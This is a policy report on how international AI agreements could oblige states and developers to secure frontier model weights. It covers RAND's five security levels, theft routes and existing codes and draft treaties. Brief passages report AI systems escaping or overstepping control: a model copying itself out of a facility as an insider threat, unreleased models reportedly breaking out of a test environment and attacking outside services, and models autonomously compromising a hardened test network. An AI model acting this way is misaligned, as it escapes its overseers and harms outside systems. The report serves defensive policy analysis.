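# Weight Security Obligations in Proposed International AI Agreements

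## What frontier weights are and how an agreement could protect them

A weight security obligation is a duty, binding or voluntary, to prevent the theft, leak or unauthorised transfer of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Several proposals for international AI agreements would place this duty on states, because a rule about who may build powerful models is less effective once others can copy them. The proposals mostly concern frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

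### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies them by its weights and adds the results, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for each possible next word. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, using a vast quantity of text, to improve these predictions, and the final weights are stored in a file.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into,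 but this is a small piece of information that many employees know, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the weights.

Copying a frontier model's weights over a fast connection takes hours. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then 10¹² bytes (1 terabyte), or 8 × 10¹² bits. A line that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second moves it in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. At two bytes per weight, the time doubles. At 1 megabit per second, the 1-terabyte file takes about 93 days. Several of the stricter defences rely on slow connections for this reason. A model's answers are far shorter than its weights, so a slow enough connection can still carry the answers while making it nearly impossible to copy out the file.

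Once model weights are stolen, the developer cannot get every copy back. Theft leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice it. RAND remarks that most intrusions by the most persistent hacking groups go on for years before discovery. The developer's filters and account bans run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. Whoever holds the copy can run the model unmonitored, copy it again, and train away its refusals. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models among the most capable of their day, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

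A government cannot return stolen weights the way it can return a seized ship, because it cannot prove to the other side that it kept no copy. Nearly all the useful measures in an agreement between states therefore have to take effect before weights are lost.

Access to weights is easier to restrict than access to a developer's other secrets because few people need to handle weights directly. A developer can lock them behind an interface that runs the model without releasing the file. Researchers, however, must know the training methods to do their jobs, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave work. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with this knowledge separately and points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. A duty that covers only weights leaves the methods exposed, and a rival that has them and enough chips can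 train a comparable model.

### How weights leave a developer

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. These methods rely on outside intrusion, insiders, suppliers or physical access. Besides theft, an agreement has to address deliberate transfer.

The familiar way to steal weights is to break in from outside. Attackers exploit a software flaw or trick an employee out of a password, then work inward to the servers that hold the weights. Small teams can get partway. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI. After breaking in, a thief must still find the weights and move a terabyte of data past the network's monitoring. State intelligence services have better tools,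 above all zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

Insiders start with more access to the weights than outside attackers do. RAND's list includes bribes, extortion and job candidates planted by a foreign service. The experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, though they disagreed about much else. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also counts an AI system that tries to copy itself out of the facility as a distinct form of insider threat, though the draft has no measures specific to it yet. IFP, a think tank in Washington, reports a related incident from July 2026, in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services.

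A developer's security depends partly on the security of the suppliers it gives access to. RAND recommends that developers facing serious criminals monitor their whole supply chain, including air conditioners. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model on limited release. Someone trying to steal weights could start from the same kind of access, though reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights.

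Physical attacks range from cheap devices to military force. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Other attacks read secrets from a machine's electrical or radio emissions, and the most extreme are armed break-ins and military takeover. No company can guard a building against an army, which is one reason weight security becomes a matter for governments.

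In a deliberate transfer, someone with authority over the weights gives them away. A developer may install a model on a customer's own machines, or publish the weights for anyone to download. A government might press a company to give it or an ally a copy. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret, and it warns that weights will be much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. Treaty drafters cannot assume the threat is a foreign thief, because the state that promises to guard the weights may also want to pass them on.

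### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 report also introduced the scale that most later discussion uses. Each level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the strongest attacker a developer can expect to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; guarded data centres |
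| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state services in their standard operations, which they can mount more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data; chips that shield weights even during use; four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top secret intelligence; eight layers |

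The levels are cumulative, and strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. If a developer has strong network security but has forgotten a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, the weights are only as secure as that copy.

RAND defines each security level by the kind of attacker it would probably stop, then lists the measures that experts think this would take. A developer could adopt every measure and still fail to stop the attacker. Inspectors can check the measures, but nobody can directly observe whether they would stop a foreign intelligence service. RAND describes the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a treaty that required "SL4" would use the term for a purpose it was not designed for.

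The experts also agreed less about the higher security levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top of the scale ranged from the belief that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as strongly about limits on outgoing data. An agreement aimed at rival states would have to rely on the security levels that experts disagree about most.

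In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the frontier developers, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to it within six months of choosing to. Thiergart and colleagues drafted the task force's first attempt at a standard. They assume an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion, several years, and the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. They propose keeping weights in enclaves, each inside a single facility on a network with no outside connection, with a physical cap on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers would have to be made on encrypted drives. They concede that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

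Much of this takes years to prepare. Developers have to construct the buildings, and they have to talk to chip makers while a chip is still being designed. They may also need the state's help. The draft leaves open whether private vetting of staff can ever be good enough, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, treats SL5 as out of reach without government facilities and counterintelligence. Parties to a treaty that required SL5 from the day it came into force could therefore comply only if they had started preparing long before.

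### Where the leading developers stand

At the end of 2026, the best public evidence puts OpenAI and Anthropic around SL3. The Financial Times reported on 4 December that security reviews had found both companies highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither is fully at SL3.

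Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact grade, which also rests on only two unnamed people. The objection matters less for the question of state attackers, because Anthropic had already said in an August risk report, as Faisal recounts, that sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days were outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer meets that bar. IFP likewise told the US government in its 2026 recommendations that well-resourced state-backed groups can steal weights now and that the companies cannot prevent it.

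Other developers' security levels are harder to determine. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on a model's capabilities, but it doesn't show which level the company has reached. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, found no details that would make the plans credible. A developer's actual practices may also fall short of its overall level. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which would fail a basic SL2 measure.

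### Three forms of agreement

Companies cannot negotiate with foreign states on their own behalf, and *AI Security Priorities* predicts that any lasting international approach will require governments to deal with each other directly. Proposals for such dealings take three forms, which differ in who is likely to steal the weights.

One such agreement is a treaty that limits AI development. Its parties, including rivals, would agree not to train models with more than a set amount of computation, or not to build models with specified dangerous abilities. Some support for slowing down comes from inside the industry. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Under such a treaty, the weights that need guarding are those of existing models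 and of new models the treaty permits. The likely thief is another party to the treaty. Each government would promise to guard its own models well, while its intelligence service would stand to gain if other parties guarded theirs badly.

In a coalition, friendly states share chips, models or research with one another, and each must meet a security standard to join. The main threat of theft comes from outside the coalition, and members that fall short of the standard can be cut off. The coalition is most vulnerable through its least careful member, because a copy of the weights stolen there is as useful as one stolen from the best-guarded laboratory in the group.

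In a joint project, several states build models in one laboratory or in shared data centres. That could leave a single set of weights to protect, perhaps in a single building. But the staff would come from every member state, so each government would have potential insiders, and each would have a motive to take a copy home.

The security level that weights need depends on who might try to steal them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to keep weights from rogue actors, by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. In theory, SL3 should be enough against terrorists. It may not stop pariah states, since RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Only SL4 or SL5 would be enough against a major power.

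Any agreement that requires developers to protect weights has to settle five questions. The first is which models it covers, since guarding all of them would be wasteful and guarding only the newest might miss dangerous older ones. The second is what standard developers must meet, which could be a named security level, a list of measures, or reasonable care. The third is who checks compliance, since an inspector who can find a weakness in the defences could also exploit it. The fourth is what happens after a failure, since a penalty can't retrieve copied weights. The fifth is who pays, which could be the developer, its government, or other states that benefit from the added security.

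## Security standards that governments and companies have already accepted

Drafters of a treaty on weight security could start from texts that many of the relevant governments and companies have already accepted. In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers. In May 2024 a group of companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with a chapter on safety and security. The Council of Europe, a human rights body of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The table lists these texts from least to most binding.

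| Text | Whom it binds | Attackers to stop | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | Nobody; developers may choose to follow it | Insiders and outsiders, of no stated strength | Developers report on themselves | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed, by promise only | Insiders and outsiders, of no stated strength | The public, from frameworks that companies publish | Reputation |
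| EU code, with the AI Act behind it | Developers that put the most capable models on the EU market | Insiders, non-state outsiders and anyone else the developer expects | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | None | A conference of the parties, from states' own reports | No set penalty |

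None of the standards in the table explicitly requires a developer to stop a foreign intelligence service, which would be the main threat under a treaty between rivals.

### Hiroshima and Seoul

One of the Hiroshima code's eleven actions covers security. Developers should store weights, and work on them, in a suitably secure environment with limited access, to reduce the risk of break-ins and unapproved release. They should also have a process for managing vulnerabilities, and an insider threat programme that matches the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. These measures address most of the ways weights get out, but the code doesn't specify how strong the protection must be, so a company that guards its trade secrets badly can guard its weights just as badly and still comply. Since April 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published developers'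 answers to a questionnaire about the code, which is voluntary and involves no inspections.

ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports 16 initial signatories to the Seoul commitments, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. They promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards for their proprietary and unreleased weights. Read strictly, the promise only requires them to spend money, and almost any amount would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover weights that a company publishes. Zhipu has since released several of its strongest models for download, so its promise applies only to the weights it keeps private. Still, a Chinese developer and its American competitors have accepted the same wording on weights, which a treaty could use as a starting point.

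The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Google DeepMind's recommended security levels appear in one such framework. However, each company sets its own thresholds and can later change them without anyone else's approval.

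### The EU code and the law behind it

The EU code is also voluntary, but it explains how to comply with a binding law. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). According to the European Commission (2025), developers can rely on the code's security chapter to comply with these duties. Companies that don't sign the code, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, must show that they comply in some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models, and thinks it may shape expectations elsewhere.

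According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the central commitment in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is to protect models and their infrastructure from unauthorised release, access and theft throughout the lifecycle. A developer first writes down a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and any others the developer expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The developer then inventories every place that holds the weights, encrypts the weights, hardens the interfaces that reach them, and vets staff with access, or takes other measures that achieve the same purpose. The duty ends once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

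The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) was stricter on paper than the final version. It would have required developers to meet at least RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, and to aim for SL4 or SL5 where appropriate. The final version doesn't specify a level, which makes the standard harder to measure and, for now, easier to meet.

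The code's reference to "expected" attackers could in time prove stricter than an SL3 requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic already roughly meet SL3, but expected attackers will plausibly include intelligence services as models become more worth stealing. Anthropic signed the code, though its current safeguards don't cover state attackers with new chains of zero-days. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models, could ask whether a company may leave out an attacker it plainly expects. Treaty drafters could learn a good deal from the office's answer about how much a flexible standard can require.

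The AI Office gets its information mainly from the developers. Signatories send it a report on each model before putting the model on the market, and the law firm BCLP notes that they must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. That period begins when the developer learns of the breach, so an undetected theft does not trigger the deadline. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, enforcement starts in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

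For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be €600 million, enough to justify a large security budget. But the fine is for inadequate protection, so a developer that took every reasonable step could still suffer a theft and owe nothing.

The chapter allows simplified compliance, such as exemption from some reporting, for small and medium-sized enterprises and for "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. These firms still have to protect their weights.

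Special treatment for smaller companies makes less sense in AI than in most industries. Under the EU's usual definition, a company with fewer than 250 employees counts as small or medium-sized if it also has low sales or a small balance sheet. An AI start-up with 50 researchers, billions in funding and no product could qualify. The security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so any small firm that benefits has weights worth stealing. It probably also has few security staff, and the AI Office would know less about it than about Google.

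The AI Act also leaves gaps that a treaty would have to fill. It applies to models that developers place on the EU market, and it excludes military and national security uses. A developer may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it. The model is most valuable to a thief during that period, which is also when it is least clear whether the Act applies.

### The Council of Europe convention

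The Council of Europe's convention was the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council's members negotiated it with the United States, Japan and Canada. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains nothing about weights.

The closest provision is an article on reliability. States are to promote reliable AI systems, as appropriate, through measures that could include security requirements. The article's purpose is to protect people from systems that malfunction or that someone has tampered with, so it doesn't directly address theft, since a stolen model may work perfectly.

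States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and defence is outside its scope. For private companies, a state can either apply the convention's principles directly or address the risks by other means. The convention is therefore the least useful of these texts for weight security, even though it is the most binding, because a government could ratify it and comply fully without having any rule about weights.

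### The AI Diffusion Rule as a coalition

The United States came closest to an enforceable international system for weight security with a domestic regulation. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have used American control of advanced chips to make other countries and their companies meet American security requirements.

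The rule had three working parts:

- **A control on weights.** Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, with exceptions for trusted companies. The control also reached some weights made abroad on chips that depend on American technology. Published weights were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best published one.
- **Tiers of countries.** The United States and 18 close allies had nearly free access to chips. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes had almost none. Most of the world sat in between, with a national cap of around 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.
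- **Chips in return for security.** A company could get past the caps by becoming a "validated end user". It had to meet American standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff, including a baseline that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud.

Large cloud companies from the top tier also had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power inside that tier, and could place no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. This kept most of the machines that could hold frontier weights in countries the US government trusted.

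As a coalition design, it answered the questions that the voluntary texts leave open. The US Commerce Department would check compliance, and a company that failed would lose its special access to chips. That penalty affects future supply, so it works even though nobody can take back copied weights. The security standard itself was weaker, because it was a baseline for unclassified government data and wasn't designed to stop another state's best hackers.

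The design also depended on American dominance in chips. A country that could buy good enough chips elsewhere had less reason to accept the terms, and middle-tier governments, including some US allies, disliked their status. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so nobody found out how it would have worked in practice.

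### Export promotion and case-by-case review

The Diffusion Rule required foreign buyers to earn access through security. The Trump administration replaced that single bargain with several separate policies, the first of which was to sell more by winning foreign buyers over. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes the plan of July 2025 and an order that set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes complete packages of American AI technology around the world. The packages are supposed to include security measures for the models, but the order contains no fixed standard for weights.

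Government control over particular models returned in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and worked with the company to strengthen security before making them available. The power to hold back a model until its developer improves security gives a government strong leverage, but in this case the government used it on one company, without a published standard that others could prepare for.

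That same month President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, and officials then wrote a framework for reviewing new models. They have kept the framework private, but the press has reported some of its contents. A second article in Fortune (2026) describes a 30-day review during which submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees would have limited access. If the article is accurate, this is the most specific American requirement so far for the physical handling of frontier models, but it would apply for only 30 days and developers take part voluntarily.

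Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and writes that outsiders cannot tell, among other things, which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. There may be a good reason for this secrecy, since a detailed account of how the government guards models would help an attacker. But it also prevents allies from adopting the standard or checking their own developers against it, whereas the Diffusion Rule, which annoyed many governments, was public.

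### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not cover weight security. President Trump and leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which has since appeared on the list as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding.

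Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the Accord's commitments at length. Companies should have internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees them all. The controls are for monitoring what models can do and how they behave, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for preventing models from hacking into systems. The commitments address threats from the model itself and do not mention anyone stealing a copy of it. At most, the Accord covers one way weights could leave, because a model that broke into other systems to copy itself out would violate the clause on hacking.

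The follow-up deadlines have the same gap. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors' conclusions. A company could include weight security in its January standards, and its auditor could then check it, but the announced terms require neither.

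Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though she has an interest in the answer because her own firm sells this kind of assessment. A rival government would be unlikely to trust an auditor that the company picks, pays and briefs on the scope of the work.

The Accord is weaker on weight security than the commitments an earlier White House obtained. According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, seven companies made non-binding commitments about future frontier models in July 2023. One was to protect unreleased weights with cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards, and companies later used similar wording in Seoul. The seven included Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the 2026 Accord. Both rent data centres to other AI developers, so a serious rule on weight security would have to cover them.

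### Why a fixed standard ages

Attackers will keep improving after governments sign a treaty, whatever it requires, and they have recently improved very fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path for the model to find.

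OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and about $50. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the network to withstand attacks for much longer.

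Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. No security team was watching the network, and a good one might well have noticed something over the 15 hours. The target was an ordinary corporate network rather than an isolated enclave with a physical cap on outgoing data. The result is therefore evidence about the middle of RAND's scale, but only weak evidence about the top.

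The AI Security Institute cautions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that its results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. This condition is less reassuring if the weights are stolen, because a copy whose refusals have been trained away is close to what the institute tested. The thief could then use that copy to help steal the next frontier model.

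RAND's SL2 is meant to stop a professional hacker who can spend up to $10,000 on an operation. At the median cost, that now pays for 59 attempts on a network like Zero Energy. The SL2 measures have not changed since 2024, but the same budget buys a far stronger attack. If a treaty requires those measures, a developer can comply fully while its real protection falls. Requiring developers to stop a certain kind of attacker instead would keep the obligation current as attacks improve, but compliance would be harder to check.

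The EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter* takes a third approach, in which signatories accept that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art. This improves on a fixed list because the standard changes with industry practice, but it does not necessarily keep up with attackers. If every developer is around SL3, then SL3 is the state of the art, even if a foreign intelligence service could easily break in.

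Defenders have the same models, which could slow the ageing. Richard Horne, the head of the UK's cyber agency, says AI now helps people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. A well-staffed AI developer may be able to fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. One that takes weeks to install patches probably won't, and a treaty's minimum standard exists mostly for developers like that.

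To keep the standard current, governments could leave the technical requirements out of the treaty's main text and let an expert body revise them, perhaps whenever a model defeats a test network built to the current standard. They would then not have to renegotiate the whole treaty. The EU's experts took nine months to write their code, while the best models went from defeating a small, weak network to defeating a hardened one in about seven months. Construction time is a harder limit, because the strongest defences take years to build. If an expert body raised the standard to SL5 with immediate effect, developers that had not already started building those defences would be in breach.

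## How draft treaties and coalition plans handle weights

A draft treaty from November 2025 would halt the development of superintelligence. It has detailed rules for chips but almost none for weights. A plan from July 2026 would let development continue slowly under American and Chinese supervision. It would keep the weights secure and make nearly all the research public. Other proposals call for security audits but don't specify how secure a developer has to be.

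### A halt that leaves existing weights alone

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would stop progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task, possibly for decades. Most of the draft rests on four limits:

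- Parties ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- They ban post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP.
- Developers must report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared facility that the parties can monitor.

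The training limit is low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, would already have broken it, having taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at ten times that limit. The chip limit makes the training limit hard to evade because training a banned model on undeclared chips would be very slow. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need 7.3 days at good efficiency to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

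The articles on training, chips and research do not give developers a general duty to secure their weights. A party must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving AI chips, and even broken chips count as working until someone certifies their destruction. These articles have no such rule for moving weights, although many existing models were trained with more computation than the treaty would allow for any new one. Some clauses restrict what inspectors can copy or carry away, but these are meant to prevent leaks through monitoring.

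MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement comes closest to stating a general duty. It says the treaty's technical body would coordinate "fit-for-purpose security standards" at monitored facilities. This could become a real obligation, because nearly all large clusters would be in those facilities, so most frontier models would run there, and the technical body could update its standards without renegotiating the treaty. But the phrase doesn't specify whether the standards would protect the weights, the monitoring equipment or just the building. The standards would also be tied to the facilities, so they might not cover a backup copy of the weights on an ordinary storage server elsewhere.

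Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025 and expected many of them to be public by the time a treaty took effect. They concede that nobody could stop people from using those models, which is one reason MIRI's draft pays more attention to training. Governments could still prevent large modifications, so the draft sets a separate, lower limit for post-training. The draft counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so the limit would also apply to someone who stole an older closed model and tried to improve it.

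How much the omission matters also depends on how dangerous existing models are. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, because controls would then have to cover the use of models as well as their training. They judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If that is right, a leak is bad but tolerable. This is harder to believe now that GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into the UK's hardened test network in every run, without further training. The longer governments take to agree on a halt, the more dangerous existing models will be when it starts, and the more harm a leak could do under a treaty without a weight security duty.

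A thief could also use a stolen model below the treaty's limits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes, enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. The thief could run the model on a cluster of this size, which nobody has to declare, and could retrain it for a week without reaching the reporting threshold. The cluster would take about 73 days to reach the 10²³ limit on post-training.

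The draft is much more explicit about secrecy for research than for weights. Parties would have to prevent banned research within their borders, and could not fund, teach, publish or share it, because better methods undermine fixed limits on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, so a run of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, too small to need reporting, could match what takes 10²⁴ FLOP now. MIRI's thresholds therefore work only if governments suppress new methods, whereas MIRI treats securing the weights of existing models as mostly futile.

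The penalties follow the same priorities. A party would have five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected breach. If the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, confirmed a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the party give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, states could take targeted cyber or military action against a project to build superintelligence. Losing a model to thieves would not in itself break the limits on training.

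### Audits without a security level

Several other proposals do include security requirements for developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and outlines its own, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would require audits of a developer's models, governance and information security once the developer trains a model above a compute threshold. If AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, found the risk unacceptable, states would have to make sure development paused.

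The treaty would ideally cover civilian and military models, whether companies or governments build them. That would close a large gap in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, which both exclude defence. The outline also makes no exception for an international research laboratory, unlike several of the proposals it reviews.

The security duty in Scholefield and colleagues' outline is vague. It doesn't name a security level or the attackers that a developer must be able to stop, so an auditor could use either RAND's SL2 or SL5 and be consistent with the outline.

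They also leave the threshold for the safety institutes to set. In the other proposals they review, the starting threshold ranges from 10²¹ FLOP, in a treaty drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10,000 times that (10²⁵ FLOP), in one from the campaign group PauseAI. A strict security rule at the lowest threshold would cover a great many models that no foreign intelligence service would bother to steal.

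Accredited private firms could carry out the security audits under public oversight. Scholefield and colleagues draw on an argument that these audits are less likely to involve sensitive information than tests of the models. That may be true of a paperwork check, but a serious audit of weight security has to establish where every copy is and how someone might reach it, which is information a thief would want. The people who do this work therefore seem to need at least as much vetting as those who test the models.

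The outline also has no provision for responding to a leak. The power to pause development appears under model audits, though it could be read as covering poor security too. Scholefield and colleagues separately recommend that companies report incidents of harm caused by AI. But a theft might not count as such an incident until someone used the stolen model to cause harm, and by then a report would be of little use to other developers.

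Some proposals in the review back similar duties with stronger incentives. Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an International AI Organisation certify whole countries. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the plan includes information security requirements for developers above 10²⁴ FLOP, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A government that let its companies neglect security could therefore lose export markets. The plan resembles the American AI Diffusion Rule, but it does not need one country to dominate chip production, because the reward is access to many countries' markets. It covers only civilian AI, so a military laboratory could hold the most dangerous weights and remain outside it.

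Miotti and Wasil's treaty also includes security requirements, and its parties would meet at least once a year to review its threshold. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a longer plan from the campaign group ControlAI that Miotti wrote with Tolga Bilge and two others, favors training computation over the number of weights for deciding which models to regulate, because it is easier to monitor. Training computation is a sensible measure for catching new models before anyone finishes training them. But how well a developer has to guard an existing model should depend on how much harm a thief could do with it, and neither number measures that.

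Bilge's own draft treaty goes further than an audit by allowing only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP. It would forbid anyone, including the laboratory, to develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fewer places would hold powerful new weights, but one of them would have staff from many countries.

### Open research and locked weights

*AI 2040: Plan A* takes a very different approach to secrecy. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, previously wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Plan A presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies keep training new models, but both governments can see how the companies use their chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that a politician who prefers another AI policy should be able to show that it leads to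 an outcome at least as good as the one in the scenario.

One of its supplements, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, sets out what would stay secret. It treats weight security that can withstand nation-states as a basic condition of every version of the plan, because leaked weights would greatly accelerate covert projects and make misuse more likely. Neither outcome would necessarily be fatal, but weight security will probably be necessary once models are as capable as top human experts.

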